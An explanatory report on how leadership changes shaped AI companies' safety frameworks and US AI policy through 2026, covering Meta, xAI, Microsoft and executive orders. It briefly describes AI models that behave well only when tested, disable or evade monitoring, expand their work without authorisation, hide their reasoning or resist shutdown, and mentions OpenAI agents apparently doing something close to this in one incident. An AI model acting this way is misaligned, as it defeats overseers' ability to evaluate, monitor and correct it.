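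Leaders have a good reason to keep even an expensive safety commitment if they expect rivals to follow their example. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that rivals would, and called this a "race to the top". It was partly right, since by its own account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But publishing a framework is much easier than halting work on a valuable model. Amodei did not expect rivals to copy a pause, and based on the model, he was probably right as long as there were several close competitors. This was still his own judgement, and it also suited Anthropic's business.

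Coxon complained that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their competitors around the world than about safety, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders shared his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, so it would remove much of the company's reason for not stopping alone.

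Without such a law, Anthropic's case for carrying on is the one it made in February, that a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. Critics can reply that every company in the race can say this, and that a company with Anthropic's resources speeds up the race by taking part. The disagreement is partly about facts, because it depends on what OpenAI, Google and the others would do if Anthropic stopped. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does little to settle this, since OpenAI already had another powerful model on sale and its rivals had no reason to think it was dropping out.

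## Did new leadership at Meta, xAI and Microsoft change their approach to safety?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened safety commitments under the same leaders. At Meta and xAI, the technical leaders changed while Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk kept control. If these companies' approach to safety changed along with their technical leaders, people without the final say may influence it too. Microsoft has no controlling owner. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also stayed, but in 2024 he set up a new AI division and hired an outsider to run it.

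### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the best before-and-after comparison for Meta and xAI, but it doesn't cover Microsoft. It uses 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and how well it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence comes from published documents and news reports, and some comes from a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. Seven outside experts grade each company from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a D 1 and an F 0.

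In the 2024 edition Meta did worse than xAI, according to the United Nations University. The two have since changed places:

| Edition | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | F | D- |
| December 2025 | D (6th of 8) | D (4th of 8) |
| July 2026 | D+ (4th of 9) | F (7th of 9) |

Meta's latest gain may be tiny. Its earlier grade, a D, covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, and it now has 1.32, so it gained between about 0.02 and 0.32 points. xAI's score changed more, falling by at least 0.35 points to 0.65.

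In 2026 the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which might have lowered xAI's score. But both count towards the current harms grade, which makes up only a sixth of the overall score. To explain the whole 0.35-point fall in xAI's overall score, its current harms grade would have had to drop by at least 2.1 points (0.35 × 6), from above a C to an F.

A more serious problem is that the institute can grade only what it can see. It acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to trust companies' official reports. Answering its questionnaire is also one of the indicators it grades. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not, so part of the gap between their grades reflects how willing each company was to talk to the institute.

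### Meta's new technical leaders

Meta changed its AI leadership after Llama 4, released in April 2025, was "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026). *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) says this led Zuckerberg to rebuild his entire AI organisation. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Some of the best people from Scale's safety and evaluations lab came with him. In August 2025, Meta split its AI division into four teams and put Wang in charge of the one that develops its main language models, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

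Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, left in November 2025 to start a company. In November 2026, by contrast, Meta's AI chief, Wang, warned that humanity may lose control of AI (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026) and called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems (The New Indian Express, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, 2026).

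Zuckerberg kept control of Meta's spending. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a joint interview with Wang, he recalled preparing at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before either of them had seen the new models, and asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?"

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first frontier safety framework in February 2025, before Wang arrived, and a rewritten one in April 2026. The main differences between Meta (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are these:

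| | First framework | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| A model is "high" risk if | It gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| At the "critical" level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
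| Published reports | Model cards and research papers | A detailed safety report for each frontier release |

The section on loss of control focuses on two failures that Meta thinks it can measure. In the first, its staff can no longer judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. In the second, they can no longer monitor the model in use because it disables or evades the monitoring.

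Meta also changed the baseline it uses to judge danger, which is less obvious but may matter just as much. Both frameworks cover only catastrophes that AI would newly make possible. In 2025 Meta defined these as outcomes nobody could achieve with "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models that rivals had already released. If a rival's model could already help an amateur make a weapon, Meta could have argued that its own model added nothing new. Since April 2026, Meta has compared the danger with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so that argument no longer works. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction a year earlier, when it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals.

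The institute's reviewers thought that Meta had weakened its promise to pause, and the change of label from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" suggests the same. But Meta still promises to continue developing a critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, so the rule is closer to the old one than the new label suggests. Elsewhere in the same framework, however, Meta requires only that the risks be "within acceptable levels", which it does not define.

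The new framework also makes it much clearer who is responsible. But Wang leads the work on Meta's models and also supervises the director of alignment and risk, so he has to judge the safety of a product he is under pressure to deliver. The reviewers noted that Meta's board has no stated power over releases.

### Did Wang cause the change?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers observed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the change of leadership. The new framework fits Wang's views, and he brought in people who knew how to test models. LeCun seems unlikely to have sponsored a section on loss of control, though he was a research leader and may not have had much say over such a document.

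Other factors explain at least part of the change. Meta wrote its first framework to honour a pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit. That framework probably did much to raise the company's grade from an F to a D, and Wang had nothing to do with it. The institute also links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind expanded its own framework to cover misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, without a change of leader. Meta would therefore probably have published a longer framework under almost any leader. Wang more plausibly influenced its contents, especially on loss of control, but no public record shows who drafted it or who objected.

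### From open models to closed ones

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and in its first framework it said it intended to keep releasing models openly. It didn't publish the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's team. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

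The timing fits Wang's arrival better than LeCun's departure. Executives in the new division were already discussing a closed model in July 2025, according to an encyclopedia article on *Meta Superintelligence Labs* that cites *The New York Times*, and LeCun left four months later. But Zuckerberg may already have been considering closed models when he hired Wang. This is the selection problem again, since the failure of Llama 4 could have led to both Wang's hiring and the change in strategy.

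Meta still releases some models openly. On 15 October 2026, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes as built for coding and agentic work. It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

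Keeping the best model closed makes it harder for criminals to misuse. It also stops competitors from getting a very expensive model for free, so the decision would make commercial sense even for an executive who did not care about safety. Meta's own tests of Muse Spark do not show which motive was stronger. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported strong safeguards and no dangerous level of autonomy, but those safeguards are reliable only while Meta runs the model itself.

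Meta's record on everyday harm is much worse than one might expect from its new framework. The institute's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, incidents involving sexual companion chatbots, and Meta's decision to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. Wang's framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not have prevented any of these.

### xAI without its co-founders

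Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others. At least half of them had left by February 2026, when SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI. Musk controls SpaceX, so he remained in charge of xAI.

The xAI risk framework that the institute's reviewers graded in 2026 dates from August 2025, before several co-founders left. Parts of it are more precise than Meta's. For example, xAI counts malicious use as catastrophic if it poses a real risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But xAI names nobody with the authority to stop a release, has no advisory or audit body, and does not explain how crossing a threshold would affect a release. The reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

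xAI received an F for current harms. The reviewers criticised the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with its chatbot, Grok, and the use of Grok to make fake nude images of real people, including minors. The public outcry over these images began around the new year, so the merger cannot have caused the problem. Nor did Grok's troubles begin when the co-founders left. It praised Adolf Hitler in public posts in July 2025, while most of them were still at the company.

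The departures may still have weakened safety at xAI by removing people who could argue with Musk. There is too little evidence to tell whether any of them had restrained him, or whether their successors were less careful. xAI's safety work was weak under both groups, which suggests that Musk's priorities mattered more than the change in leaders, or that neither group had much power to change those priorities.

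Musk's public statements are a poor guide to xAI's priorities. He backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and the call to slow down in September 2026, but the reviewers noted a gap between what he says and what xAI does.

### Microsoft's new division

Nadella hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in March 2024 to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Suleyman had argued for containing powerful AI before he joined, so any move towards stricter controls on models would fit his earlier views. Microsoft published its frontier safety framework in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft 25% on whether it has an executive in charge of risk, because the framework mentions a similar role without giving details. Of the 12 developers studied, only Anthropic scored higher, with 75%.

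On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited six weeks of public comment. Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four main rules. The models must never:

- resist correction or shutdown;
- expand the scope of their work without authorisation;
- adopt goals that nobody gave them;
- hide their reasoning from human auditors.

OpenAI's agents had done something close to the second and fourth of these in that summer's Hugging Face incident. The draft appeared two months after OpenAI understood what had happened and two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Microsoft may have written it in response to the incident or started it much earlier. Anthropic had already published a rule against resisting shutdown, so that part of Suleyman's code was not new.

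Microsoft's changing relationship with OpenAI is another possible reason. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI limited its ability to pursue AGI independently, and it relied mainly on OpenAI's models. Once Microsoft was building more powerful models itself, it needed rules for them regardless of who ran the division. Failures of Microsoft's chatbots are also weak evidence about Suleyman's approach to safety, since the fault may lie in a model that OpenAI made.

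Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the shutdown rule but point out that it does not specify who at Microsoft controls shutdown. With no Index grades and only a draft code, there is too little evidence to credit Suleyman with changing Microsoft's approach to safety.

### Do leaders below the owner matter?

| | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stayed in control | Zuckerberg | Musk | Nadella, under an ordinary board |
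| What changed below | Wang arrived; LeCun left | Many co-founders left | Suleyman took over a new division |
| Written safety policy | Broader, with named decision-makers | No named decision-maker | Draft code for its own models |
| Evidence that the new leaders caused a change | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

Meta provides the best evidence that new leadership affects a company's approach to safety. Its owner stayed the same, but the company began to treat loss of control as a serious risk after someone sceptical of that risk left and someone who worries about it took charge. California's SB 53 alone does not explain the change, because xAI also has to comply with it and did much less. However, xAI has a different owner, so the contrast may reflect the differences between Zuckerberg and Musk as much as those between the companies' technical leaders.

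Zuckerberg also chose Wang, gave him his authority and can take it away. Wang's influence therefore partly reflects Zuckerberg's choices, and it may last only while the two men agree. The powers in the new framework belong to the post of chief AI officer, so a successor with LeCun's views would inherit all of them, including the power to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

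## How much of US AI policy changed when the presidency did?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind most of Joe Biden's AI policy. The revocation looks like a clear effect of the change of president, since no accident, court ruling or new law had forced it. Its practical consequences are harder to judge, because agencies had already finished much of what Biden asked for and some of the rest had never taken effect.

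### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its best-known part required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The term meant large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control.

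Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report that too. Running flat out, such a cluster would need 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general threshold, and only about 17 minutes to reach the biological one. (Real clusters never run at their theoretical maximum, so the true times would be longer.)

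Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. The Commerce Department could therefore demand test results, but the order gave it no power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Biden also wanted cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and he used his emergency powers over foreign commerce for this.

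Other parts of the order applied to the government itself. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, had to write rules for agencies' use of AI, and each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidance on testing models and managing their risks.

The main biosecurity measure was a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that sellers would notice a customer trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. The framework was voluntary for sellers, but agencies that funded life-science research had to require their grantees to buy from sellers that followed it. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) contrasts this with OMB's rules on AI, which did not apply to research grants.

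### The reversal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a single order that cancelled 78 orders and actions, where it was listed 59th, in section 2(ggg), according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Axios (2025) reported the next day that the Trump administration had not yet offered a new approach.

Executive Order 14179, which followed on 23 January, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. He also gave OMB 60 days to revise its rules and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

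At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025).

The White House released the action plan on 23 July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan as emphasizing deregulation, building permits, government purchasing and export controls. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the plan consists of actions for the federal government and places no binding obligations on developers.

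Trump met more resistance when he turned to the states. The House had passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, proposed by Republicans, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders then considered adding one to the annual defence bill but dropped that idea too, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's AI law took effect on schedule three weeks later.

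### Work already finished, and rules never in force

Many of Biden's instructions to agencies were to study something and report back. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, judged that the repeal "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed these tasks before Biden left office. On 10 January 2025, for instance, the health department published the AI strategy he had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the reports were "available for everyone to build on" whether or not Trump rescinded the order.

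This description fits the studies but not the reports from AI developers, because a study is useful once it is finished, whereas test results on last year's models reveal little about next year's. The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, and Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that the department received answers. The department didn't propose a permanent rule until September 2024. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months.

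Biden left office before the department finalized the rule. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, Trump's general freeze on new regulations then paused it, along with a January 2024 draft rule for cloud companies. ARI also reports that some Republicans in Congress thought Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. Trump cut off a regular reporting system that had produced one survey and still had no permanent rule.

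The reporting rule might not have survived even if it had been finished. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department completed another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips to most countries. Four months later, under Trump, the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce that rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits the government for Congress. A finished reporting rule would have meant more paperwork for Trump's officials, but they could also have declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it.

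### Words and practice

OMB's rules for agencies are a good place to compare words with practice, because the two administrations wrote documents for the same purpose, in March 2024 and April 2025. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that the White House announced the new version would "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Chief AI officers would now be "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk.

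The texts differ much less than that. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found that the second memo is about a third shorter, at 9,700 words against 14,700, but defines AI in the same way. Agencies must still publish lists of their AI systems and stop using any high-impact system, such as one that helps decide who receives benefits, that does not meet minimum safeguards. Friedler worked on AI policy in Biden's White House and contributed to the first memo, so she has some reason to find that it lasted, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) independently reached the same conclusion.

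Some of the changes do affect people. Trump's OMB removed explicit discussion of equity and the requirements that agencies notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and let them opt out. It also dropped election systems and many uses in education from the list of systems agencies must presume to be high-impact, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026.

These memos govern how federal agencies use AI. They were never meant to test whether a company's next model could help someone build a weapon, so their stability does not show that policy on the most powerful models was equally stable.

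The word "safety" became a liability. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes Kara Frederick, who became a special assistant to Trump, as saying that the term "AI safety" had been poisoned, though she didn't think "the Wild West" had worked out in other areas of technology. The AI Safety Institute lost the word from its name in 2025 but kept its work on testing models. According to ARI, the Commerce Department set up the institute under older powers, not under Biden's order as many people believe, so revoking the order did not close it.

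Several other projects also continued after the document that established them was revoked. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* notes that the revocation did not directly cancel guidance NIST had already issued, including its companion guide on generative AI. The renamed institute began work on standards for AI agents in February 2026, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which argues that federal policy now gives safety and bias less priority and cybersecurity more.

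The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, grew. It began in January 2024 with 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists 13 agencies and 28 private contributors, and reports that more than 600 research teams have received support. Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, also a product of his executive order, stayed in force for over 16 months after Trump revoked the order. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reports that Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

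| Part of Biden's policy | Outcome | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on models and tests | Ended | One compulsory survey; the quarterly rule never took effect | Federal Register; ARI |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Ended | Never got beyond a draft rule | ARI |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Replaced | New rules keep most of the safeguards | Friedler and Selbst |
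| Equity measures in those rules | Ended | OMB removed them in April 2025 | Friedler and Selbst |
| Chief AI officers | Kept | Each agency must still have one | Brookings |
| NIST guidance | Kept | Documents already issued stayed in place | Baker McKenzie |
| Research computing pilot | Kept | More agencies and partners joined | Wilson Center |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Replacement ordered | Trump told his science office to revise or replace the framework | Trump's order on biological research, May 2025 |
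| National security memorandum | Replaced | Stayed in force until June 2026 | Fudan University |
| AI Safety Institute (set up alongside the order) | Renamed | Continued to test models | ARI |

Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) predicted that the repeal could be "more of a rebrand". That was right about most of the table but wrong about the first two rows, the only ones that placed legal duties on private companies. The policies that ended were mostly things companies would have had to do, while the government kept mostly what it did itself or offered to others. For catastrophic risks, the first row matters much more than the rest, because voluntary testing shows the government only what developers agree to share.

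### The handover of 2021

The presidency had also changed parties four years earlier, with far less effect on AI policy. Trump signed two AI orders in his first term. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, they boosted research funding and set principles for trustworthy use of AI in government. Biden revoked many of Trump's other orders within weeks of taking office but left both of these in place. He later gave his chief AI officers the responsibilities that the second one, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, had created. He also based his plan for cloud companies partly on a cybersecurity order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office.

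Friedler and Selbst say Executive Order 13960 survived partly because Congress told OMB in 2022 to draw on the order's principles, and partly because agencies had by then made their plans and inventories. This explains why the order was still in place in 2025, but not why Biden kept it in January 2021, almost two years before Congress acted.

The most likely reason is that he had no objection to it. The principles included safety, transparency and accountability, and they applied to agencies, not companies. Congress had also passed the National AI Initiative Act at the start of January 2021, so both parties already supported federal work on AI. Few voters cared about AI before ChatGPT. Thrower found that presidents revoke only about a quarter of all executive orders, which suggests that leaving an order in place is normal and that the 2025 revocation is the one that needs explaining.

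The 2021 handover shows that a new president from the other party is not enough to overturn AI policy. But the comparison with 2025 is imperfect, because Biden inherited much less AI policy than Trump did. If Trump's first-term orders had required companies to share test results, Biden might have revoked that requirement, or his opponents might have attacked it.

### Trump, his party, his allies and China

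The American election of 2024, like Britain's that year, was not mainly about AI, so the change of president and the change of policy are unlikely to have had a common cause. It is also unusually clear what would have happened if Trump had lost. His opponent, Kamala Harris, had personally announced the draft of OMB's rules two days after Biden signed his order, and she would almost certainly have kept the order. The revocation and the end of compulsory reporting therefore depended on who won the election.

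It is unclear whether these changes depended on Trump personally. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order and, as quoted by Software Improvement Group, to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Executive Order 14179 repeats the phrase "human flourishing". Any Republican elected on that platform would have had a strong reason to keep those promises. But Trump's campaign largely controlled the platform, so it was not fully independent of him.

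Trump's record suggests that he had no long-standing objection to this kind of policy. Axios noted in January 2025 that his first-term orders had pursued aims similar to Biden's. Michael Kratsios, who had helped write one of those orders as a White House technology official, was among the advisers Trump chose in 2025 to review what agencies had done under Biden. Between 2020 and 2024, however, AI safety had become associated with a Democratic president, and the technology industry had become much more interested in who would be in power.

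Part of that industry was close to the new administration. According to Axios, smaller AI companies, represented by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, felt they had not pushed hard enough over Biden's order and had since made inroads with Trump's team. David Sacks, the AI adviser who helped lead the review, was himself a venture capitalist. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, describes him as the person who best embodied the team's approach.

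The table is consistent with their influence, since compulsory reports ended while free computing power and voluntary standards survived. Larger companies, by contrast, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had joined a coalition of more than 45 groups, which ARI helped to organise, that wanted the AI Safety Institute established in law. Industry support probably helped the institute to survive, but there is no record of a company persuading Trump to revoke the order, which he had promised to do long before the review began.

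Trump's team cited competition with China more often than any other reason for the change, but it is the weakest explanation, because Biden had faced the same competitor. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* points out that controls on chip exports began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. The timing doesn't fit a new Chinese threat either. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order six months before Trump revoked it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, only on the day of the revocation.

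The same worry can also support opposite policies. Biden's officials wanted test results partly so that the armed forces could rely on American models, whereas Trump's saw such demands as an obstacle to winning. In March 2026, Trump's administration withdrew a planned replacement for Biden's chip rule. A former official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that this probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve dominance while protecting national security. Two months later, although neither the president nor the rival had changed, the White House was considering an order on testing advanced models before release.

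## Why did the Trump administration turn towards testing AI models in 2026?

During Trump's first year back in office, his officials mostly tried to free AI developers from obligations. Then, between April and December 2026, they asked developers for early access to their most capable models, made one company withdraw two models for 18 days, and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Trump was president throughout, but his main AI adviser left in March 2026, and a new AI model alarmed much of the government in April. Either event could have caused the change, and they happened within weeks of each other.

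### The dispute over military use

At the start of 2026, the administration was fighting Anthropic over safety limits on its AI model, Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions.

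On 27 February Trump issued a directive against Anthropic on social media. A few days later the Department of War sent the company two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

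This dispute was about who sets the limits on a model and had little to do with testing. But Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, so when the government later began asking developers to volunteer their models for testing, they already knew that they could lose business by refusing this administration.

### Sacks leaves and Mythos arrives

David Sacks, who had helped lead the review of Biden's AI policy, stepped down as AI adviser on 26 March. He was a temporary "special government employee", limited to 130 days of work in 12 months, and he said he had used his allotted time, according to Bose, a Reuters reporter. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but does not run policy.

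His departure is a little like the natural deaths that Jones and Olken studied, because a legal limit set its timing. But its effect is hard to measure because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only weeks later. The company said it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not know about, in every major operating system and web browser. The think tank CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss what the model might do to banks. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

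On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the White House was studying an order under which new models would reach the public after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", Goldman reports. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so this idea was much bolder than anything in Biden's order.

Mythos explains the timing better than Sacks's departure does. Officials talked about Mythos constantly that spring, and the order Trump signed addresses the danger Mythos had revealed. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities but sets up no tests for whether models can help make biological weapons or escape human control, both of which Biden's order had mentioned. If Sacks's absence had simply let supporters of AI regulation get their way, they would probably have asked for a broader order.

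### What the June order does

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. Some were already on their way to Washington when he called off the signing, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). He signed a revised version privately on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

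Much of the order is about defending computers. Trump told agencies to strengthen their own systems and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share newly discovered software flaws and distribute repairs. The part that concerns developers works like this:

1. Agencies design classified tests of hacking ability. Using these, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
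2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that such a requirement would have needed a statute anyway.

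Biden's order required developers to report their own test results. Trump's is weaker because it is voluntary, but stronger because it invites developers to hand over the model itself, which lets the government run tests that the company did not think of or did not want to publish. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see some continuity with the voluntary commitments of 2023, in which developers promised Biden's White House that they would test models before release. They also warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

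The order alone may not have changed much. CSIS notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May.

### From 90 days to 30

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed text. The signed text added the Commerce secretary to the consultations and cut the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, so the cut went about four-fifths of the way to their position.

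If a developer plans to give its trusted partners a new model on 1 September, the government can have the model from 2 August under the signed order. Under the May draft, it could have had the model from 3 June. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June and had GPT-6 Astra on the market by 28 September, 94 days later, so the draft's 90-day review could have taken up nearly all the time between one generation of models and the next.

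Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump in the hours before he cancelled the May signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, and that OpenAI had supported the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites an unnamed source who said that Sacks secured the shorter 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. The same article reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause against licensing.

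Some of this probably gives Sacks too much credit. According to CSIS, the earlier draft also relied on voluntary sharing, so he did not need to cancel the signing to keep sharing voluntary, although he may have had to defend that provision afterwards. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also calls the two versions nearly identical. Trump may have needed little persuading, since one of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that the president "just hates regulation". People who describe private conversations with a president also often have reason to exaggerate their own influence or a friend's.

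Even so, the episode shows fairly well that an adviser who leaves loses influence over what the White House drafts. After Sacks left, officials took a draft that he reportedly hated all the way to a signing ceremony. He could still reach the president, though, and that seems to have been enough to delay the order by 12 days and cut 60 days from the review. Had he still been the AI adviser, the draft might have been milder from the start or might never have reached Trump's desk. The White House would probably still have done something about Mythos, since Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, both favoured some oversight.

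### Eighteen days offline

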